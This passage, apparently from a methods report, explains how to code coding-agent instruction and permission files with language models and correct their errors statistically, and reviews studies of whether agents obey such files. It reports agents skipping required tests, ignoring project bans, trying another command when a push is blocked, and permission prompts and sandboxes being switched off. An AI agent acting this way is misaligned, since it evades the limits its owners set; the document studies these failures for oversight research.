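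A researcher can look for the bias by coding the same files with models from two vendors. The invented figures below show the share of provisions labeled as grants.

| Coding model | Files drafted by Claude | Files drafted by Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30% | 24% |
| GPT | 26% | 24% |

Comparing scores down the columns, where both models read the same files, is more informative than comparing them along the rows. Along the first row, Claude finds more grants in Claude's files than in the Codex files, but that gap could be real. Down the columns, the two models agree on the Codex files and differ by four points on the Claude files, so at least one of them treats the two sets differently. Awuni and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. Comparing along rows made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing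 down columns gave both a bias of 7.6 points. Only human labels can show which of the two coding models is wrong about the Claude files.

### Safety training

Developers train models to avoid harmful output and to be careful with risky requests. A coding model with this training might score a permission by how dangerous it sounds instead of how much authority it gives. For example, it might score "You may delete any file in `tmp/`" differently from "You may rename any file in `tmp/`" because deletion sounds alarming, even though both are grants.

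The closest evidence comes from labeling tweets. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three small open models on several tasks, including identifying hate speech. Human labelers had marked 43% of the sample as hate speech.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 43% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 75% |
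| Qwen | 7% | 53% | 71% |

Mistral and Qwen flagged far too much. Zephyr flagged too little offensive language, missing 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3% of the others. Kotte also tried prompts that emphasized safety, told the model to act as a mere labeling function, or let it reason first. None of these prompts fixed the errors across all three models.

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets matches the true share of 43% only because its false positives and false negatives cancel out at that level. With the same error rates, it would report 28% in a sample where the true share was 10%, and 51% where it was 60%. Similarly, a coding model that gets the overall share of grants right in a mixed collection of agent files could overestimate the share for vendors whose files contain few grants and underestimate it for vendors whose files contain many.

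The study also found that the models used the neutral label too often. Human labelers had judged 67.5% of a sample of tweets about abortion to be against it, but the models put the share between 28% and 44%. Models coding agent files could similarly overuse the codebook's "information" label for provisions they tend to avoid judging.

This is weak evidence about current coding models. All three models had about seven billion parameters, and they differed in their data and basic design as well as their safety training, so Kotte doesn't claim that the safety training caused the errors. Broad permissions are also a very different subject from hate speech. A researcher can easily test the possibility by writing pairs of provisions like the two about `tmp/`, which give the same kind of authority but differ in how risky they sound, and checking whether the model labels them differently. For paired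 comparisons, the prompt should ask which agent has more freedom and avoid words like "dangerous" or "safe".

### Commands in the coded text

An instruction file consists largely of commands to a language model. The coding model is also a language model, so it may follow a line instead of classifying it. Statutes rarely pose this problem because they address officials. The risk is greater for files written mostly as direct orders, so it could also differ between vendors.

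Replies that don't give a label are easy to count, but the count needs a baseline because models sometimes ignore the answer format on harmless text as well. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to their insurance questions and found 14 (about 1%) that may have expressed a judgment in the model's own words instead of choosing one of the options.

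For agent files, the most relevant evidence is indirect. The words that Zarzycki's models copied from the files almost always matched the originals, so the models can't have abandoned the task often. But this check wouldn't detect cases where a model copied a line correctly and the line still influenced the label. To measure that effect, a researcher could have the model label the same provisions twice, once as written and once as a description ("The agent must run the tests before committing"). Any systematic difference would come from the form of the text, since the authority is the same in both versions.

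### Human coders are inconsistent too

Human coders also have biases and often disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three authors, all doctoral students in political science, independently labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Their agreement ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. On the seven more reliable tasks, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and those same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44.

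Models also had more difficulty with the texts that people found hard to code. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% of the time when they didn't. A clearer codebook for one task raised agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models. Much of what looks like model error may therefore be due to unclear definitions.

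The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the students had no training on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases. Professional coding teams usually train together and discuss such cases. The low alphas are also partly due to rare labels. In four studies where fewer than 14% of texts had the label, the students' alpha was below 0.45 even though they gave the same answer more than 85% of the time. Grants are about as rare in many legal texts, so a low alpha for grants doesn't necessarily mean the coders were careless.

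People's errors can also be systematic. Kotte cites research showing that labelers' identity and beliefs affect what they consider harmful language. A security officer and a developer who hates approval prompts might similarly disagree about whether "Check with the team on big changes" limits an agent.

Human coders are biased too, which is a good reason not to treat their labels as the truth but a weaker defense of a score produced by a single model. Three people with different biases will disagree, which shows the researcher that something is unclear. A researcher can also assign coders to files at random, so that a strict coder reads about as many of one vendor's files as of another's. That turns the coder's strictness into random error. A single model reads every file, so random assignment can't separate its reaction to a vendor's style from what the vendor actually lets the agent do.

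Using many models does not necessarily remove bias, because they may share a reading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. Where the grading rules left a question open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 came close to the majority's reading, and none consistently adopted the other. If a codebook for agent files leaves a similar gap, near-unanimity among models could make a debatable choice look settled.

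## Checking and correcting automated codes with human labels

People can't read every file in a large collection, but they can code a random sample of provisions. Comparing their labels with the coding model's shows how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and a researcher can use this to adjust the model's totals. The adjustment works only for averages over many provisions. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, so anyone who needs to know what one agent may do still has to read that agent's files.

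### Drawing the sample

Suppose a company has 18,000 prose provisions from vendor A's agents and 2,000 from vendor B's. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 from vendor B. The company should instead sample each vendor separately and, within each vendor, each type of file, such as main instruction files and those in subfolders. If people code 200 provisions per vendor, each sampled provision represents 90 provisions for A and 10 for B, so an overall average has to give each of A's nine times the weight of each of B's. Permission files need only a small sample, because a parser makes the same mistake every time and a few examples will reveal it.

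Provisions from the same file tend to resemble each other, so a sample of them is less informative than its size suggests. If people code 20 provisions from each of 20 files and the correlation within files is 0.1, the usual formula gives a design effect of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 400 labels are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. Coding five provisions from each of 80 files would raise that to about 286, but the coders would have to read four times as many files for context.

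Rare constraint types need extra sampling. Say the coding model flags 200 of the 20,000 provisions as time limits. People check 100 of these and find that 60 are right. They also check 300 of the 19,800 unflagged provisions and find one time limit that the model missed. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives an estimated total of 200 × 0.60 + 19,800 × 1/300 = 120 + 66 = 186 time limits, or 0.9% of provisions. Without weights, the estimate would be 15% (61 of 400).

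Checking only the flagged provisions would measure the model's precision but not its recall. Yan could tell how much the keyword search had missed only because somebody also read whole files. Even with the 300 unflagged provisions, the estimate is imprecise, because one miss in 300 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 365 missed time limits in the collection. The company can narrow this range by sampling more heavily among unflagged provisions that contain words like "until" or "expires", as long as it records each provision's probability of selection.

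### Two coders and an adjudicator

Two people should code each sampled provision independently and without seeing the model's label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgments, because seeing it earlier could have anchored them. The model's labels then helped identify some cases that people had overlooked.

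Suppose the two coders agree on 360 of 400 provisions. Both call 60 of them grants, both call 300 something else, and each finds 20 grants that the other doesn't. They agree 90% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder uses the label for 20% of provisions, so two people who applied it at random at that rate would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieve:

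kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

If both coders called only 4 provisions grants and 356 something else, and disagreed on the other 40, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.11. The researcher should therefore report kappa separately for each label. A single kappa for all four labels could hide that the coders can't agree on what a constraint is.

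Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and is also 0.69 here. It has the advantage of handling more than two coders and provisions that some of them skipped.

Human coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can misread a difficult provision in the same way. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this with two imperfect coders who labeled a tenth of 50,000 texts. When they treated the coders' majority label as the truth, their estimate of how strongly a characteristic of the text predicted the label was 41% to 85% too low, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The estimated share of texts with the label was more accurate on average, with a bias below one percentage point, but its intervals contained the true share in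 only 43% to 82% of runs, presumably because different pairs of coders erred in different directions.

Their solution is to have an expert adjudicate a random part of the human sample, then use those decisions to correct the remaining human labels, which in turn correct the model's. They suggest adjudicating 10% to 25% of the sample, mostly where the coders disagree. The expert also has to review some agreements to find errors that both coders made. With only 400 provisions, the company can have the expert adjudicate all 40 disagreements and, say, 90 of the 360 agreements. This would not remove the expert's own bias.

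### Why a second model can't replace people

A second language model is much cheaper than a second human coder, but two models can agree most when they make the same errors. For example, if 20% of the provisions in a collection are grants, two models might each find 90% of the grants and wrongly flag 15% of the other provisions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 76% of provisions. If their errors are identical, they agree on every provision, and both label 30% of provisions as grants.

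Language models are likely to share errors. *BEATS* (2025), a test suite for bias in language models, lists as a limitation that the judging models and the models they judge have similar training data. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* found that most of its 26 models were on the same side of a question that divided the human examiners.

If a researcher uses human labels to calibrate one model and then treats that model's output as the truth, the model's remaining errors go unchecked. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) did this for 39 of its 54 test cases on code quality, and it acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model. Disagreement with a second model is still a good way to find provisions worth a closer look, but the researcher also needs to check a random sample of the provisions on which the models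 agree.

High agreement among people doesn't justify automating a coding task either. Across the 37 tasks that Baumann and colleagues studied, human agreement did not correlate significantly with how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

### Correcting for known error rates

The earlier formula for the measured share of grants also works in reverse. If the human sample supplies the model's recall and its false-positive rate (the false alarm rate in that formula), a researcher can solve for the true share:

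true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If the measured share is 0.30, recall is 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.15, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20, a third lower than the measured share.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers and adds a method for allocating the human labels to narrow the confidence interval.

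The correction matters most for rare labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. Correcting for these error rates hardly changes a measured share of 20%, but lowers a measured share of 5% to 2.2%. A measured share below 3.2% would produce a negative estimate, which usually means that the error rates are uncertain or don't apply to the texts. The study calculated its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random rather than single pairs. A researcher who codes agent files should likewise draw whole files, because provisions in the same file are related.

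The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the human-labeled sample as in the full collection. The share of grants can differ, so error rates measured in one collection can in principle be used to correct another. Doing so is risky, as the comparison of vendors below shows.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, skip the error rates and work with the average error. The researcher averages the model's labels over all provisions, counting a grant as 1 and anything else as 0, then subtracts the model's average error in the human sample. Here is a sample of 400 with the same error rates as before:

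| | Humans: grant | Humans: no grant |
|---|---|---|
| Model: grant | 72 | 48 |
| Model: no grant | 8 | 272 |

The model overcounts grants by 40 (48 false labels minus 8 missed grants), so its average error is 40/400 = 0.10. If its measured share of grants over the whole collection is 0.30, the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

The model's labels improve the estimate when the sample happens to be unrepresentative, although here the human labels alone also gave a share of 0.20. If the sample had by chance contained slightly too many grants, with a share of 0.21 by the human labels and 0.32 by the model's, the average error would be 0.11 and the corrected share 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. The estimate moves down because the model found a larger share of grants in the sample (0.32) than in the whole collection (0.30).

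With n human labels and N model labels, the 95% confidence interval is the corrected share plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N).

The variances here are 0.13 and 0.21. With 400 human labels and 10,000 model labels, the margin is 3.6 percentage points. Increasing the model labels to a million would reduce it only to 3.5 points, but quadrupling the human labels would roughly halve it.

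The next table compares methods for this case, assuming a very large collection and independent provisions. The figures for the three corrections follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Human labels | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
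| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±9.1 | ±7.1 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | ±4.5 | ±3.5 | ±3.0 |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 | ±2.3 | ±1.8 | ±1.5 |

The error-rate correction does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses the human sample only to estimate the model's error rates and ignores how many grants people found in that sample. So it makes little sense when the human sample is a random sample of the collection.

The tuned version comes from *PPI++* (2023), which points out that the original method can give wider intervals than human labels alone if the model is inaccurate. The tuned version starts from the average of the human labels and adds a fraction, called the weight, of the adjustment calculated from the model's labels. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight in this example is 0.57.

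According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), how much human labeling the tuned version saves depends on the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. That squared correlation is 0.43 here, so about 230 human labels with the model give the same precision as 400 without it. By the paper's formulas, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true grant shares of 20% and 25% needs about 1,090 human labels per vendor without the model and still needs about 600 with it.

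The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy or the pattern of its errors, but it does depend on how the researcher collects the data:

- The human sample must be a random sample of the provisions that the estimate covers, or the formula needs weights.
- The human labels must be correct, since the method adjusts the model toward them.
- The model's labels must not depend on the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition. A researcher who rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the 400 provisions will underestimate its errors elsewhere, so prompt development needs its own set of labels.
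- The simple interval formula requires independent provisions. If they come from a few files, it will be too narrow.

### Design-based supervised learning

Oversampling rare types makes some provisions much more likely to be selected than others. Design-based supervised learning, the method in Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows for this. It requires only that the researcher knows each provision's chance of selection and that none is zero.

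The method first trains a statistical model on the human labels to predict what a person would say about each provision, given the coding model's label and other information such as the vendor or the length of the file. It makes each prediction without using that provision's own human label. Every provision then gets an adjusted label:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection,

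where the second part applies only to provisions that people coded. Suppose ten similar provisions each have a prediction of 0.3 and a one-in-ten chance of selection. People code one of them and find a grant. Its adjusted label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3, and the other nine stay at 0.3. A label of 7.3 is meaningless for a single provision, but the ten average 1.0, which is what the person found.

If every provision is equally likely to be selected and the prediction is the coding model's label, the average of the adjusted labels is the same as in prediction-powered inference, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The adjusted labels can also be used in a regression, for example to test whether files with more edits grant more authority. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists an R package, `dsl`, that does the calculations.

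Egami and colleagues note that the whole collection has to be available when researchers draw the sample for human labeling. Labels from a sample drawn in January therefore can't guarantee a valid correction for files that developers write in June.

### Where the corrections help

In practice, the correction has often saved few human labels. Egami and colleagues estimated how common various labels were in existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, where the language model was 78% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 percentage points with human labels alone to 4.3 with the correction, about the same improvement as adding 35 human labels. For toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

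*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference (PPI) on regressions with four datasets. On average, both came closer than human labels alone to the result from labeling everything by hand, and DSL did better than PPI. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They used at least 200 expert labels throughout because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

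Baumann and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found a significant difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, which was on average a lower error rate than that of any method that used a model's labels.

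Correction does less harm than the 60 points suggest, because the uncorrected analyses found more real differences partly by treating thousands of unreliable labels as facts, which also produced the false findings. Comparing correction with using human labels alone is fairer, but the two studies' results conflict on that comparison. One reason may be that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the right answer, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often results fell on the right side of a significance threshold.

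There is also a theoretical reason why a correction can do harm. The tuned version uses the same small human sample to estimate how much weight to give the model. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and n human labels, the correction helps only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 for 100 labels. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. They recommend splitting the sample, which raises the threshold to about 0.14.

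A decent coding model easily exceeds these thresholds (the correlation in the example is 0.65), but a model can exceed them and still save little work. In the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues coded, GPT-5 greatly overused the label for the agent's role and behavior. The squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is only about 0.07, so the tuned version would save about 7% of the human labels. The original version would make the interval 29% wider than with human labels alone. People might as well code this topic without the model.

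Newer models don't always save much human labeling either. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the best language-model predictions narrowed the intervals for survey averages by just 1.2% to 1.4%. The gains should be larger for agent files, though, because labeling a sentence is much easier than predicting how people will answer a survey.

Keeping the model's probabilities may help. A coding model might assign a 99% probability that "You may update packages without asking" is a grant and a 55% probability that "Use your judgment with dependencies" is one, but label both as grants. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full set of probabilities instead of just the top label can materially affect the precision of a corrected regression.

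A sensible procedure is to start with about 200 human labels and calculate the squared correlation between them and the model's codes for each codebook category. If it is 0.4 for grants and 0.05 for time limits, the model is worth using for grants, but time limits need more human reading.

### Correcting a discretion score

The discretion score multiplies two ratios, so errors in one change the effect of errors in the other. Suppose the model labels 30% of a vendor's provisions as grants and 40% as constraints, while the corrected shares are 20% and 50%. The frequency-based score, calculated over all the vendor's provisions, is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18 from the raw labels and 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.10 from the corrected ones. Overcounting grants and undercounting constraints both raise the score, and together they nearly double it.

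The researcher needs to correct the grant share and the constraint share separately, before the multiplication. Subtracting the 10-point error in the grant share from the finished score doesn't work, because that error adds 0.05 to the score if half of the provisions are constraints, but 0.09 if a tenth are. The error-rate formula doesn't work on the finished score either, because the score isn't a share of provisions and has no recall or false-positive rate. Similarly, when Chen, Guo and Li compare the risk of an event in two groups, they correct each group's rate before dividing one by the other.

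The denominator, P, may also need correcting, because it depends on the model's labels if the researcher leaves information out of the count. If the model labels 30% of provisions as grants and 60% as relevant, the delegation ratio is 0.50. If the corrected figures are 20% and 50%, the ratio is 0.40. To get a confidence interval for the final score, the researcher can draw whole files at random many times, repeating all the corrections and the multiplication each time.

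These steps give one score for all of a vendor's provisions, which generally differs from the average of the files' individual scores. People have to code complete files to estimate that average. The researcher then scores each of these files twice, once from the human labels and once from the model's, and subtracts the average difference (model minus human) from the model's average over all files. This is prediction-powered inference with files as the units, so 400 provisions from 20 files count as only 20 observations.

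The type-based score practically requires complete files, because it depends on whether each type of constraint occurs anywhere in a file. A corrected share of provisions isn't enough to determine this, since time limits that make up 1% of all provisions could be spread over a hundred files or concentrated in three.

### A separate check for each vendor

Using one set of error rates for both vendors would halve the human work, but it can enlarge a false difference between them. The table shows both kinds of correction for the earlier example, in which the vendors had the same true share of grants and the model's recall was 0.90 for both, but its false-positive rates were 0.10 and 0.20.

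| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 26.0% | 34.0% | 8.0 points |
| Corrected with a shared false-positive rate of 0.15 | 14.7% | 25.3% | 10.7 points |
| Corrected with each vendor's own rate | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

The shared correction subtracts the same amount from both vendors, which doesn't change the gap between them, and then divides by 0.75, which widens it. The divisor gets smaller as the model gets worse at telling grants from other provisions, so a worse model produces a larger false gap.

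*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be with real data. A language model judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
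| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its recall exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Even the best method estimated only the direction correctly, and its interval missed the true value. A coding model whose recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 0.75, as in the grant example, would do much better.

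Even when a test finds no significant difference in error rates between vendors, a shared correction can still distort the comparison. On math questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the judge assessed the two models, and their true accuracy was nearly equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Re-checking after an update

A new version of the coding model needs a new correction, even if the files are the same. Suppose the old version has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, and the new version has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If the true share is 20%, the measured share drops from 30% to 23%.

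This check takes little work because the human labels stay valid. The company runs the new version on the provisions that people have already coded and recalculates the errors for each vendor. It should do the same after any change to the prompt. But if it has used those provisions to choose the new version or improve the prompt, people must code new provisions for the correction.

A change in the files takes more work to handle. If a coding agent's `/init` command starts drafting instructions in a different style, the coding model's error rates may change for that vendor alone, and the company can't detect this from the old human labels. It therefore needs a new random sample from the new files. To find out whether last month's edits widened its agents' authority, the company can have people code each file's versions from before and after the edits. The analysis then uses the change within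 each file, so lasting differences between files don't add noise to the estimate.

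## Whether coded files match what agents can and will do

A discretion score describes a set of files, and the agent itself can differ a lot from that description. Written freedom is what the instruction and permission files allow. Enforced freedom is what the software lets the agent do. Used freedom is what the agent does in practice without a person's approval. The table compares the three for the invented online shop, whose agent runs in manual mode.

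| Action | Instruction file | Software | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit a change without running the tests | Forbidden | Allows it | The agent skips the tests |
| Update a package | Allowed without asking | Asks the user | The agent has to wait |
| Edit a database migration | Forbidden | Asks the user | The user approves and the agent makes the edit |
| Run `git push origin main` | Forbidden | Blocks it | The agent tries another command |

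A permission rule binds the agent whatever the model decides, but only for the commands it covers. A prose instruction works only if the model follows it. Users can also expand what the agent is permitted to do during a session by approving a request or turning off the permission prompts. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, turned off the prompts in four coding agents with one command-line option each, and the option for Codex also removed its sandbox.

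The vendor's system prompt can narrow the freedom an agent uses in ways the owner's files don't show. If the prompt limits the agent to commits the user requests, the shop's allow rule for `git commit` gives the agent less freedom than it seems to.

### Do agents obey their instruction files?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to find out what affects whether the agent follows instructions. The instruction file required the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had this comment, so the instruction must have caused it wherever it appeared. McMillan then varied the files around the instruction.

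| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the instruction | Five places from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, but for position and number of files, the data can't rule out effects of up to about six percentage points.

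Extra background text lowers the discretion score, but in McMillan's sessions a file 20 times as long had no detectable effect on obedience. This is another reason to leave out background information when counting provisions.

The task affected compliance much more than the files did. The agent added the comment to 84% of functions when it built a button, but only 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. With identical files, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 68% of functions and Opus 4.6, the more capable model, in 55%. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, although McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and it didn't happen in every task.

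A harmless comment is an easy request, so these rates may not apply to an instruction such as "Ask before deleting files". Anthropic has since released newer models, which may follow instructions more often.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents followed written instructions in real projects. They used one language model to extract instructions from 621 versions of instruction files and another to write a checking script for each instruction. They ran each script on the commits agents made while that version of the file was in force. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54% in every relevant commit and 37% in none. The average compliance rate was 60%.

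The split between "always" and "never" is probably less sharp than it looks. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that 27 didn't implement the instruction correctly, often because they treated an example in the file as a literal requirement. Such a script would report a violation in nearly every commit, even if the agent had followed the rule. Other scripts reported compliance when they found nothing to check. A quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

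The study also had no comparison group of agents without the file, so an agent that followed a naming convention may just have been copying the surrounding code. The scripts could check only instructions that leave a trace in the project's files. This excludes "run the linter" and would exclude most duties to ask for approval.

### Rules that tell the agent to stop

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested rules that are closer to limits on authority. The researchers had four agents fix problems in open-source projects that regulate AI-generated contributions. In one condition, the rule stayed wherever the project had put it. In another, the researchers quoted it in AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents.

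| Rule | Left in place | Quoted in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Do not submit AI-generated work | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% |
| Leave a critical step to a person | 0% | No estimate |

The figures for rules left in place are low partly because agents rarely opened the file containing the rule. They did so in only 3.5% of the runs where they didn't load it automatically. But quoting the ban barely helped, as three agents still never refused and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. The results for leaving a step to a person come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

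The user had asked these agents for a contribution that the project banned, a conflict that an owner's own file would usually avoid. Agents might be more likely to obey a limit that the user wrote. Still, a ban and a duty to run checks each add one constraint to the frequency-based score, and these agents treated them very differently.

Software limits don't depend on the model's cooperation. In Dhuri's experiment, a filter in front of a test server blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent. The filter could do this because Dhuri had listed the forbidden requests in advance, and no one can write such a list for an instruction like "Use your judgment".

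### Obedience and task success

Other experiments test whether instruction files help agents finish their tasks, but an agent's success rate is a poor guide to whether it follows instructions. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured task success and policy compliance on the same 500 programming tasks. Averaged over four models, agents solved 82% to 84% of the tasks, depending on the software that ran them, but complied with only 56% to 58% of the applicable project policies. Collecting the policies in one local file raised compliance by about nine percentage points.

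Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) mainly studied task success in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They tested coding agents on existing benchmark tasks with machine-written instruction files, and on new tasks from projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Agents succeeded slightly less often with the machine-written files and slightly more often with the developers' files, but neither difference was statistically significant. The files raised costs by more than 20% on average.

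Gloaguen and colleagues also looked at the agents' tool use, which bears on whether they obeyed the files. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may be because projects that mention `uv` are the ones that use it. But agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools with the files than without them. They seem to have followed many of the instructions, and the extra work helps to explain the higher cost.

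Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured task success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The tasks came from three Python projects, and success meant passing hidden tests. In each run, the agent received either no instruction file, the full file in the prompt, or reference pages it could open when needed.

| Agent | No file | Full file | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
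| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 59% | 57% | 53% |

None of the differences was significant. Khatri examined some of the near misses and found that the agents had failed because of programming errors that no fact in the file would have prevented.

An instruction can change an agent's behavior without changing its pass rate. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the reference pages. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in a handful of tasks, so it is only suggestive, but how often an agent runs the suite is much closer than its pass rate to what a discretion score is meant to measure.

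Obeying a rules file can even reduce an agent's success. Dhuri gave four agents a file that required repeatable operations, such as payments, to check a key supplied by the caller so that a repeated request had no further effect. The same file required the agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex added the key to operations that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99% to 68%. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible because the file also required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

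### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement about instruction files comes from two versions of the same study. An earlier abstract by Gloaguen and colleagues states that the files "generally reduce task success rates", while the revised abstract reports no general improvement. McMillan cites the study as finding a reduction, and Khatri cites it as finding no significant effect.

Researchers also measured different outcomes. According to Voria and colleagues, Lulla and colleagues linked AGENTS.md files to 29% less running time and 17% fewer tokens. That conflicts with the higher costs in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, but neither result contradicts a finding about whether agents succeed at tasks or follow instructions.

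Khatri suggests that the choice of agent could explain some of the conflict. A file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and on 6 of the 15 shared tasks, only one of the two agents had such mixed results. Khatri describes the work of Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude agents, but they also tested models from OpenAI and Qwen, so the choice of agent can't be the whole explanation. Small samples are probably part of it. By Khatri's calculation, a study with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and it would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point effect reliably.

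### The same grant given to three models

Even if every agent obeyed its files, agents would choose differently where a grant leaves the choice to them. Du (2026) tested this in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* with joint decisions for two people. In one case, the two people rated five options as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
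| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

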